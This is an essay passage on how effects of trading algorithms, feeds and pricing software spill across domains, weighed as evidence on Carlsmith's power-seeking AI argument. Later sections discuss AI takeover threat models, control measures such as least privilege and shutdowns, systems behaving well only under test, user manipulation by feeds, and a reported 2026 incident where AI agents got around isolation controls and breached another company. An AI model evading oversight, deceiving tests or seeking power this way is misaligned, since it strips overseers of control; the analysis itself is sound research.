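Online competition can also change how quickly prices respond to events. In *More Amazon Effects*, Alberto Cavallo (2018) tracked large US retailers that sold both online and in shops. Between 2008–2010 and 2014–2017, the average time between their price changes fell from about six and a half months to less than four. Their prices also became more uniform across the country. Both trends were stronger for goods also sold on Amazon.

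As a result, retail prices began to follow the cost of petrol and the value of the dollar more closely. If a fall in the dollar makes an imported toaster more expensive, a shop that reviews its price every six months will take three months on average to respond, and one that reviews it every four months will take two. More frequent reviews make inflation react faster, but they don't make prices permanently higher, and customers benefit sooner when costs fall.

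Cavallo attributes these changes to thin margins and easy price comparison as well as to algorithms, so his results don't isolate the effect of the algorithms. Algorithms can also make prices less uniform. In *The Pricing Strategies of Online Grocery Retailers*, Aparicio, Metzman and Rigobon later found that online grocers' prices varied more between places than those of ordinary supermarkets, partly because the online grocers' algorithms set different prices for different delivery postcodes.

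Inflation after the pandemic is weak evidence for or against wider effects from algorithmic pricing. In *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023) found that sellers changed prices much more often after the big cost increases of 2022, which helped inflation rise quickly. But sellers have a reason to do this after any large shock, whether or not they use pricing software. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, Cavallo and other colleagues found that large retailers began to raise prices within weeks, but by much less than the tariffs, so a retailer that can change prices immediately won't necessarily pass on the whole cost.

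### Hotels, courts and new laws

US courts have treated hotel software more leniently than rent software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of charging too much after the hotels all licensed pricing programs from one supplier. A federal appeals court ruled for the hotels in August 2025, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by independently buying the same software. A judge in New Jersey had dismissed a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City in 2024.

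The supplier's hotel software came from Rainmaker, the company that sold LRO to RealPage. The main difference between the cases was the use of data. By the time of the appeal, the Las Vegas guests no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with each other, and they did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. The renters did claim that RealPage's software shared confidential data between its clients, and a judge let their main case against RealPage and those clients go ahead in 2023. A supplier that keeps its clients' data separate is therefore much safer under existing federal law, even if its clients' prices end up close.

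Some legislators responded by changing the law:

| Place | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Bans rent-setting software that uses competitors' confidential data | 2024 |
| New York State (retail) | Shops must tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data | November 2025 |
| New York State (rents) | Bans landlords from using software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents | December 2025 |
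| California | Bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and bans coercing anyone into adopting its prices | January 2026 |

California's law covers every industry and makes it easier to bring a case to court. It is broader than the federal settlement with RealPage because it applies to programs that use competitors' data, whether or not the data are confidential. But it requires an agreement or coercion, so it probably wouldn't cover two sellers whose separate programs learned to keep prices high.

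The EU has relied on its general competition law. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies are responsible for illegal pricing even if they leave it to an algorithm. The US Justice Department's 2026 settlements bind only particular companies and don't set a rule for everyone who sells pricing software.

These laws are the clearest lasting effect of pricing software outside its own markets. Legislators who had never used the software changed what landlords and shops may do. But they did so to restrain the software's owners, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those owners had turned their market power into wider power.

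### Did software companies gain political power?

RealPage gained power within its industry. After it bought LRO in 2017, it supplied more than 95% of the landlords in Calder-Wang and Kim's data who used pricing software. Higher rents also gave these landlords more money, which they could have spent on politics.

Landlords' groups opposed a Colorado bill to ban rent-setting software, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025. He said he worried the bill would also stop useful software, so lobbying may not have decided the matter. Landlords and software companies failed to stop the laws in New York and California, two of the largest US rental markets.

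There is no evidence that the profits from Nessie gave Amazon any influence it would otherwise have lacked. Amazon spends roughly $20 million a year on lobbying the federal government. The profits that the FTC attributes to Nessie would cover about 50 years of that spending, but Amazon had plenty of other money to pay for it.

In 2025 RealPage also sued the city of Berkeley, California, and then New York State over their bans, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the US Constitution. If the courts agreed, legislatures across the country would find it harder to regulate pricing advice of any kind, including advice from companies outside housing.

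## What carries influence across domains, and what damps it?

How far an effect spreads from one domain to another depends on how people respond to it as well as on what connects the two domains. Restrictions, such as those legislators placed on rent-setting software, tend to shrink an effect. Political parties responded to Facebook's algorithm by posting more of the attacks it rewarded, and imitation of this kind tends to enlarge an effect.

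### Four channels

In the cases so far, effects have crossed between domains through four main channels:

- Shared owners and balance sheets. The same person or institution has a stake in both domains. UK pension schemes held gilts, so a fall in gilt prices became a problem for pensions within days. Elon Musk owned X while he campaigned for Donald Trump.
- Outputs used as inputs. People or programs in one domain rely on a number or message that comes from another. Managers look at share prices before they invest, and online shops copy Amazon's prices.
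- Dependence that forces adaptation. Parties and publishers needed Facebook's users, so a change in ranking gave them a reason to change what they wrote.
- Deliberate conversion of power. The tobacco industry's campaigns to shape laws and public attitudes are an example.

Only deliberate conversion requires anybody to intend the effect. The channels also differ in how easily people can close them. A shop can quickly stop copying Amazon's prices, but a political party can't easily leave the platform where its voters are. Deliberate conversion may be the hardest to block, because someone blocked from one route can look for another.

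In an appendix to their paper, Kulveit and colleagues list ways that the economy, culture and the state can each influence the other two. Companies can buy media outlets or pay for election campaigns. Governments decide which contracts the courts will enforce, and a stigma against an industry can stop it from hiring good staff. They also point out that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. They don't estimate how strong each influence is.

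### The false report of April 2013

A 2013 hack shows how quickly one of these channels, outputs used as inputs, can work. On 23 April, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Hackers who supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*.

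DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reported that the Dow Jones index fell by 0.9% and recovered almost as quickly. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall reduced the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. Like the trillion dollars in 2010, this was a change in market value, and sellers lost far less.

By then, trading firms could buy services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that gave each word in a news article a positive or negative score and added up the results (Fortune, *Tweet retreat*, 2013). A sentence about explosions and an injured president would have scored very negatively. Another company had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009.

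It is still unclear whether such software started the selling. R&D World reports that many analysts blamed high-frequency traders whose algorithms scan the news for signals. But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that fast traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within thousandths of a second, so he thought people traded first and programs joined in as prices fell. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

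The delay is good evidence against programs that acted on the original tweet alone, but weaker evidence against programs that waited for other people to share it. The Wire's *Collidoscope*, drawing on research by Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, describes this second possibility, in which thousands of retweets made the report look credible and companies that search social media for market news passed it to trading systems. In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Karppi and Crawford accept that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make the cause hard to establish.

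| Step | Who or what probably acted |
|---|---|
| Posting the false report | Hackers |
| Spreading it on Twitter | Other accounts, with about 4,000 retweets |
| First sales | People, on Hunsader's account, or programs that read social media |
| Further sales | Mostly programs that followed the falling price |
| Checking and correcting the report | Staff at the Associated Press and the White House |

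The correction came quickly because the false tweet was easy to check. The Associated Press disclosed the hack within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The AP's White House correspondent posted that the tweet was false, and the president's press secretary said the president was fine. The story had never appeared on the AP's news wire, which other newsrooms rely on, so anyone who checked the wire could see that something was wrong.

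Once traders knew there had been no attack, they had no reason to value American companies less than before. The fall also ended too soon to force investors who had borrowed heavily to sell, or to change company plans or government policy. Hunsader thought fast traders had gained at the expense of mutual funds and other slow investors, but he described the losses as "paper cuts".

*What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* explains the recovery from flash crashes in much the same way. But the recovery depends on people finding out in time that nothing is wrong with the economy. During the 2010 crash, some traders feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

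A true report can travel by the same route and have a lasting effect. In an article for LSE, Karppi recalled that in 2015 somebody tweeted Twitter's financial results before the company announced them, and its shares plunged six seconds later. The results really were disappointing, so there was no error to correct and the price stayed down. The speed of a link is therefore a poor guide to how long its effects will last.

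### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which drew on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow called some systems tightly coupled. In these systems, the output of one part goes straight into the next, with so little slack that people have little time to correct a mistake. If trains run an hour apart on a single track, staff may be able to move one that breaks down before the next arrives, but if they run two minutes apart, it soon stops all those behind it.

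Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous in systems whose parts also interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't immediately understand. Operators of such systems need longer to work out what has gone wrong, and tight coupling leaves them too little time. The London Review of Books' *How to make money in microseconds* applies this to the five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash. The pause was apparently long enough for buyers to return, but very short for anyone making a considered decision.

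*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with people in the industry to argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's features, complex interactions and tight coupling. It describes how safeguards interacted during the 2010 flash crash. The New York Stock Exchange's computers fell behind by up to several seconds, so trading programs received data that looked unreliable, and many stopped trading, as designed. This protected each firm but left the market short of buyers. Other orders went to the rival exchange Nasdaq, whose systems then struggled with the extra volume.

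This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause accidents by adding new interactions. But the pause in futures trading was also a safety device, and it probably helped. Some programs also steady prices by buying whenever a price falls below its recent average. According to the London Review of Books essay, nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically. Perrow did not think it explained the 2008 financial crisis, which he blamed on wrongdoing by financiers.

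Min and Borch criticize Perrow for mostly studying what happens inside a system, such as a power station, and paying little attention to its links with the outside world, an omission that matters for spillover. In April 2013 the link from Twitter to share prices was very tight, but the links from share prices to factories and government budgets were much looser. Those looser links gave people time to correct the error before it spread further.

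Whether slack helps depends on whether the correction can travel faster than the problem. In 2022, UK pension schemes couldn't move money as fast as gilt prices fell, so slack slowed the rescue more than the crisis. A slow link can also let a change build up unnoticed, as might happen if political parties became a little more negative every month.

### A model with two domains

A simple model can show how feedback changes the size of a spillover. Suppose a lasting shock of 1 unit hits a market, and each unit of change in the market adds 0.5 units of change in politics. Politics may then affect the market. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured links like these on a common scale.

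market = shock + b × politics

politics = a × market

Here a is the strength of the link from the market to politics, and b is the strength of the link back. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

market = shock / (1 − a × b)

If politics reinforces the market effect at +0.5, the original 1 in the market adds 0.5 in politics, which adds 0.25 to the market, which adds 0.125 in politics, and so on. Each round is a quarter the size of the one before, so the totals settle at 1.33 in the market and 0.67 in politics. If politics dampens the market effect at −0.5, the 0.5 in politics takes 0.25 off the market instead, and the totals settle at 0.80 and 0.40.

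| Link from market to politics | Link from politics to market | Total in market | Total in politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | +2 | no limit | no limit |

With two reinforcing links, the effects grow without limit once the product of the links' strengths reaches 1. Just below that point, a small change in either link changes the effects a lot. Raising the return link from +0.5 to +1.5 triples both totals.

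Pushback shrinks the spillover in this model but never removes it, because the pushback weakens as the problem gets smaller. Very strong pushback can also overshoot. If politics pushes back with a strength of −3 and each domain reacts fully to the other's last move, each correction is one and a half times the size of the one before, so the swings in both domains keep growing.

The number of domains also matters. Suppose there are three, and each unit of change in any of them adds 0.6 to both of the others. With only two of them connected, a change would die out, because each round trip would shrink it to 0.36 of its size (0.6 × 0.6). With all three connected, each unit of change produces 1.2 units in the next round, so the effects grow without limit, and a study that examined the domains only in pairs would miss this.

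The model leaves out thresholds, delay and memory. In practice, a circuit breaker does nothing until prices reach a limit, and a court either annuls an election or lets it stand. Because the model has no delay, it represents pushback within minutes the same way as pushback after years of harm. It also returns to zero if the shock disappears, but people who had found activists through X's algorithm kept following them after switching it off.

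The model's most serious omission is deliberate strategy. Its links are fixed numbers, but people try to change them. A company facing a new law can lobby against it, move its business or challenge it in court. A hacker can target the account that traders trust most.

### Do links between systems restrain harm or spread it?

Researchers who study how AI might gradually weaken human control disagree about the links between the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that societies have checks and balances, such as states that regulate markets, but argue that these links are "agnostic to human values", meaning that they can spread harm as easily as restrain it. For example, a company can lobby the government to pass a law that harms the public. They therefore expect that if one of these systems stops serving people, it will tend to make the others stop too.

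Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to restrain another can move the problem from one to the other. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes the profits from AI to pay everyone an income. This would ease the economic problem, but citizens would depend on the government's payments while the government no longer depended on taxes from their work. Citizens would then have less influence over the government just when they needed it more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live mainly on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

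In a two-domain model, this could look like successful damping, because the harm in the economy would shrink. But the model doesn't measure the new danger, which is people's dependence on the state.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios use "exclusively" positive feedback, which reinforces a risk, and leave out feedback that would restrain it. He thinks they treat society as a passive recipient of technology and so neglect conflict, mobilisation and backlash. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have struck over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

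He also expects people to react before the most powerful systems exist. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which society's response to the expected arrival of such systems becomes strong enough to redirect their development. A widely believed prediction that humans will lose control could then help prevent that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection about checks and balances, and they discuss taxes on AI, better democratic processes and rules that require human oversight. The charge that they count only reinforcing feedback is therefore too strong. But Jedlička is right that they say little about how organised groups would fight over AI, or what would happen if some of those groups won.

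His historical examples are better evidence that people push back than that pushback works. He accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupted them. In the model's terms, the old revolts support a negative sign but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

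Much of the disagreement is over whether people can push back only while others need them. A strike works because the employer can't easily replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away this kind of leverage. If they are right, the links that restrain harm would weaken as AI spread. Jedlička's best answer is that people who see the danger coming could act while employers and governments still depend on them. But people would have to agree that the danger was real before they had felt most of its effects.

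### Evidence from the three cases

None of the studies of trading, feeds or pricing measured both directions of a feedback loop. They are better evidence of whether a response reinforced or restrained an effect than of how strongly it did so.

| Effect | Response | Evidence on strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs make share prices less informative | Managers rely on prices less when they invest, with no known feedback to trading | An experiment on smaller US companies |
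| Falling gilt prices threaten pension funds | The government drops its tax cuts, which helps to calm the market | Strong, but machine trading did not cause the crisis |
| Facebook's ranking rewards attacks | Parties post more attacks, which gives the algorithm more to promote | The parties' own estimates |
| Rent-setting software raises rents | Legislators restrict the software | New laws, with no measured effect on rents yet |
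| Musk controls X's feed and helps Trump's campaign | Trump's government later supports X in court | One case, with money and fame as other explanations |

Facebook is the clearest example of a reinforcing loop, but even there the effects had limits. A party can't make more than 100% of its posts negative, and harsh attacks may put off some of its own voters. Facebook also weakened the loop by reducing the weight on comments and shares for some political content. It did so for its own reasons, which suggests that pushback can come from inside a dominant firm as well as from its opponents.

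Jedlička's emphasis on conflict fits the history of rent-setting software well, since tenants sued and several legislatures passed restrictions. But RealPage has sued to block some of those restrictions, which also fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that companies have an incentive to weaken whatever restrains them. If RealPage won, this feedback loop could still switch from damping the software's influence to reinforcing it.

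The closest example of a shifted burden is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled an election over alleged manipulation on TikTok. That moved the decision about a national vote from voters to judges. If the allegations were true, the annulment may have protected the election. It also set a precedent that a future court could misuse, whatever happens to TikTok.

All these responses came from societies where companies still needed workers and customers, and governments still needed voters, so they can't show whether pushback would survive if AI made people less necessary. Researchers would have to follow the same links over time to find out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation, two of the routes by which economic power becomes political power and vice versa.

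## What can these cases tell us about an AI system that seeks power?

The systems in Carlsmith's argument make plans and understand what they could do with more power. The trading programs, feeds and pricing algorithms described so far do neither, except within narrow limits. People who write about AI risk still use such software as evidence, some to argue that machine influence is already spreading and others to argue that societies are containing it and repairing the damage. Software with no wider aims may be weak evidence about software that has them.

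### Early signs of spreading influence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a feed algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users so that their reactions are easier to predict. This makes it easier to choose posts they will click.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of ordinary news posts and 25% of posts by angry activists. A program that always picks the post most likely to get the next click will show only news and get about 30 clicks per 100 posts. But suppose that after seeing 20 activist posts, the user would develop a taste for them and click on half. A program that plans ahead can show activist posts from the start. It gets 5 clicks from the first 20 posts and 40 from the next 80, or 45 in total. The user's politics may have changed too, although the program's reward depends only on clicks.

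The danger therefore depends on how far ahead the software plans. The formulas that X has published score each post by the reactions it is likely to get, so they are closer to the short-sighted program. But a company can select for longer-term effects by keeping whichever version of its algorithm brings people back most often.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research on this kind of manipulation, including some of her own. She warns that AI assistants built into recommendation systems could keep pressuring people while adapting to how they respond. The closest test on real users is the experiment that switched on X's algorithm, which changed some people's opinions and the accounts they followed. It did not test whether those people became more predictable, or whether the algorithm chose posts to make them so.

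Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extends the worry from clicks to anything easy to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he points out that trial and error is much better at reducing reported crimes than at preventing crime. As machine learning improves, he expects measurable goals to crowd out the goals people really have. Police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

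The three cases include small examples of this. Facebook counted comments as a sign of meaningful interaction, but comments could rise without interaction becoming more meaningful. The program that sold E-minis in 2010 used trading volume as a guide to how fast it could sell, but volume could rise even when the market couldn't absorb faster selling.

Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, as Facebook did when it gave comments less weight for some political posts. He thinks the systems will eventually become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about them. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

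Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem reliable. Tests might therefore fail to distinguish it from a system that wanted what its designers intended. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but they might behave well for years, until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack set off failures in so many automated systems that people could not recover control.

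Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized failures to warn them before a very large one. On this view, the quick recoveries from flash crashes are not reassuring. But the view is hard to test with either failures or recoveries, because it fits both.

Kasirzadeh's account is easier to compare with the cases. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one extremely capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. In her imagined 2040, AI has eliminated many jobs, fake content has destroyed trust, and trading systems interact in ways that go beyond today's flash crashes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

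Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall. If that were already happening in financial markets, we might expect later crashes to be harder to recover from than earlier ones. The flash crashes don't show this pattern, as prices took less than an hour to recover in 2010, 12 minutes in 2014 and a few minutes in 2022. However, a handful of crashes in different markets can't establish a trend, and she is mainly concerned with shocks that combine across domains. The gilt crisis was such a shock, but machine trading did not cause it.

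Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like the gradual disempowerment scenario, has society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh does say that restraining feedback can contain a problem up to a point, but adds that researchers don't yet know which signals would warn that the point was near.

Her scenario also doesn't require any machine to gain power, because a society can collapse without anyone taking it over. It is mainly about harm spillovers that build up, so finding that software rarely gains control of anything would be only weak evidence against it.

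### Containment and repair

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people lose control only if capable systems first gain a lot of power and then use it against human interests. Much AI safety research assumes that the first step is hard to prevent and tries to ensure that powerful systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing AI systems from gaining that much power.

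Methods for controlling AI systems include audits, monitoring, and automatic shutdowns when a system exceeds set limits. Another is the security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task. For example, a trading program might be able to place orders on one exchange but not send emails or move the firm's cash.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. A system that behaved well only during tests would be harder to catch, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that better AI can help to solve.

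The Flash Crash is one of their examples of successful regulation, because it led to new circuit breakers. It is good evidence that regulators can learn from a failure, but weaker evidence that the new rules contain crashes, since prices have also recovered without a halt. Knight Capital fits a different part of the argument, that companies have a strong incentive to control software when its mistakes cost them money.

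Feeds are their main example of where regulation has worked less well. They say that social media companies arguably gave safety too little weight, that TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, and that regulators were slow to act. They contrast feeds with transport, where it is usually easier to trace an injury to a faulty product. Even researchers disagree about which harms feed algorithms caused.

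This explanation fits all three cases reasonably well. The Flash Crash happened in public in one afternoon, and US regulators then changed the rules for the whole market. Researchers took years to estimate the effect of rent-setting software, and legislators began to restrict the software only after landlords had used it for more than a decade. The effect of feeds on politics is even harder to establish, and the European Commission has not yet fined a platform for how it ranks political posts. With only three cases, the differences in how governments responded could also reflect how much political support each industry had. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI system that gained influence in ways that were hard to trace would face less resistance than one that caused an obvious disaster.

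They think even normal AI could increase inequality, concentrate power, enable mass surveillance and damage democracy, and that these harms deserve more attention than an AI takeover. Their concerns overlap with Kasirzadeh's, but they consider such harms unlikely to be existential. They also blame people and companies who use AI for their own ends, whereas her scenario depends more on attackers.

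Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but might find out through research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can still turn out to be real. More observations of ordinary trading programs probably wouldn't settle whether this one is, because those programs are the wrong thing to measure.

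The case for containment is weakest where it relies on slow adoption. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. An AI agent that broke into computers on its own initiative wouldn't have to wait for adoption either.

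They want governments to respond by building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. But they say the US government has done little of this so far. Successful repairs after past failures are therefore better evidence of what governments can do than of what they will do in time.

### Software without wider aims

The cases may also provide very little evidence either way. A trading program that has never tried to influence a government had no reason to and no ability to work out how, so it would have stayed in its domain whether or not a power-seeking AI system would do the same.

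Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a power-seeking system would escape from its domain. You then watch a thousand ordinary trading programs for ten years, and none of them tries to leave. If you would have expected this whether or not a power-seeking system would escape, you should still think the chance is 50%. Watching programs that never try to leave teaches you little about whether a system that tried would succeed.

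The alarming evidence is also weaker as evidence about AI that seeks power. X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, but there is no sign that this shift served any goal of the software. A feed that pushes people towards whatever gets reactions can do real harm without any plan to gain power.

However, the cases involve institutions as well as software, and a power-seeking AI system would face many of the same courts, regulators, rival companies and voters. The software had no aims of its own, but some of its owners had aims outside their own domain. Musk wanted to help elect a president, and RealPage wanted to stop laws that restricted its product. Their records are some evidence of how far an ambitious owner can get.

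We can learn more from these cases about the resistance an AI system would meet than about what it would attempt. Even that evidence is limited, because a safeguard that works against errors may fail against an opponent who has studied it. The rule that paused E-mini trading in 2010, for example, did not face a program trying to avoid triggering it.

### How a general AI agent would differ

A general AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out many kinds of task, using ordinary tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. The table compares such an agent with the software in the three cases.

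| Feature | Software in the three cases | Effect of a general agent on spillover |
|---|---|---|
| One agent or many | Many programs, often competing | Likelier if agents cooperate, less likely if they check each other |
| Goals | Profit, reactions or completing a sale | Likelier |
| Planning | Limited to one domain | Accidents less likely, deliberate conversion likelier |
| Money and accounts | Programs used their owners' money | Likelier |
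| Speed | Much faster than people | Sudden harm likelier, little difference to slow institutions |
| Who converted power | People | Likelier, because the agent could do more of the work |

High-frequency traders compete with each other, so they can't use their combined share of trading to gain power elsewhere. Copies of a single AI model might cooperate more. In simulations, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without any way to communicate, and Hall warned that trading agents might develop forms of communication that people can't interpret. But avoiding a price war takes much less coordination than running a political campaign. Agents working for rival companies might also expose each other's misconduct.

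An agent can cause harm outside its domain even if its goals concern only that domain. Hall noted that if his imaginary program Flo learned to make market shocks worse, this tendency might stay hidden on normal days. Flo would cause a harm spillover but would have no obvious reason to seek control of anything outside the market.

A general agent could find such a reason. Kasirzadeh describes the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent told to maximise trading profits might realise that a new tax would reduce them and that lobbying could stop the tax. The program that sold E-minis in 2010 could not have made that connection, because it responded only to trading volume.

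Hall suggested training trading agents to follow the regulators' rule book. He also wanted firms to test whether an agent valued compliance itself or had learned not to get caught. The training would make spillover less likely if it worked, but a capable agent could make the test hard to interpret.

In July 2026, AI agents given bounded cybersecurity test tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Giving the agents a limited task did not keep them within its limits. Trading programs may have stayed on the exchange partly because they were unable to do anything else, and more capable agents won't necessarily be limited in that way.

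The incident doesn't show that AI agents can gain lasting power. For that, an agent would need to control a company's decisions, not just access its computers, and keep that control after people discovered it and tried to take it back. OpenAI was also running the agents with reduced safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that tests exist to find such behaviour before companies rely on a system, but this test affected real systems outside OpenAI.

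Better planning could prevent some accidents. In 2010, a program that predicted its own effect on the price would probably have sold more slowly. But an agent that plans can also accept a loss in one domain to gain a position in another, for instance by offering a hospital a cheap service until the hospital can't manage without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The three cases can't confirm that forecast.

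An AI system could more easily turn market dominance into wider power if it had access to money. Knight Capital's faulty software bought billions of dollars of shares, but the shares belonged to Knight, and the software could do nothing with them. An agent with its own accounts could hire people, rent computers or pay for advertising. Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources. The difference would matter here because a bank can freeze an account and people can refuse to work for an AI system.

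Least privilege would help if companies were willing to apply it. But an agent that can't spend money is less useful, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into giving AI systems more authority. A company that checks every payment could lose business to one that doesn't.

Speed would probably matter less for gaining political power than it does for trading. High-frequency traders can beat other traders by a few millionths of a second, but this doesn't help them pass a law, because a legislature takes weeks or months to vote. Speed would matter more in a cyberattack, where an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone responded. A patient agent might be harder to stop than a fast one, because people are less likely to notice a series of small changes.

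Finally, in all the cases, people converted power in one market into wider influence. Managers at Apple and Google took their companies into public health, and Musk used his money, fame and platform to help Trump. A general AI agent could do much of this work for its owner without being misaligned. It could also act for itself, as Christiano imagines, by giving officials useful advice until they came to depend on it. But unlike Musk, it couldn't hold public office or appear at a rally as a celebrity, so it would need people to act on its behalf.

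Judged by most of these features, a general agent would be more likely to cause spillover than the older software was. But the chance that a trading program would deliberately seek political power was close to zero, so even a large relative increase could leave the chance small. The comparison shows which features would make an agent more dangerous, but not how dangerous the agent would be.

### What this means for Carlsmith's fifth premise

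Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to his fifth premise, in which power-seeking that has already done enormous damage grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone. The cases provide different amounts of evidence about each step on the way to that outcome:

- Effects leave the domain. The evidence for this is good. Wider ticks changed how companies invested, and X's feed changed some political opinions. Most of the effects that researchers measured were small.
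- Control leaves the domain. There is some evidence, but only about people. Musk gained influence over a government, though he might have done so without X's algorithm. RealPage and Amazon made money without any clear gain in political control.
- Control accumulates. This requires power in one domain to help win power in the next, again and again. Musk's case is the closest, but his influence fell when he quarrelled with Trump.
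- Control becomes permanent. The cases offer almost no evidence on this. They are recent, and people could still sue, pass laws, vote or stop using the software.

We can roughly calculate how much the cases could change Carlsmith's estimate. His fifth premise assumes that the damage has already happened, so we can treat the first step as certain. The probabilities of the other three steps must then multiply to 40%. If each of the three were equally likely given the ones before it, its probability would be about 74%, though Carlsmith doesn't divide the figure this way.

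| View of the evidence | Control leaves | Control accumulates | Control becomes permanent | Fifth premise | Carlsmith's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 74% | 74% | 74% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Conversion is harder | 50% | 74% | 74% | 27% | 3.5% |
| Conversion is easier | 90% | 74% | 74% | 49% | 6.3% |
| All three steps are harder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

A reader could lower the probability that control spreads beyond the domain to 50% because RealPage and Amazon gained so little political power, or raise it to 90% on the view that general agents would be much better at turning control of one domain into wider power. Either change moves the overall estimate by less than two percentage points. The estimate falls much further if all three steps are less likely, but the cases don't justify lowering the probabilities of the last two that much.

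The steps may also be connected. An agent that is good at gaining control in a second domain might also be good at gaining it in a third, so evidence about one step could change estimates of the others. The cases would then be more informative if they included an AI system that had tried to gain control, but they include only people who tried.

Even if the fifth premise is improbable, some kinds of disempowerment would still be possible. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence without any AI system setting out to take it. Christiano imagines military leaders who keep their formal authority but find that automated institutions no longer follow their orders. Both outcomes depend on whether people can keep control, whether or not a machine has tried to seize it.

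Permanence is the hardest step to judge from past cases, because it depends on whether people can still undo what has happened. Exchanges cancelled trades after the Flash Crash, the Bank of England bought gilts, and Facebook changed its ranking. None of the software involved interfered with these repairs. A system that sought power would have a reason to make such repairs impossible before anyone attempted them.
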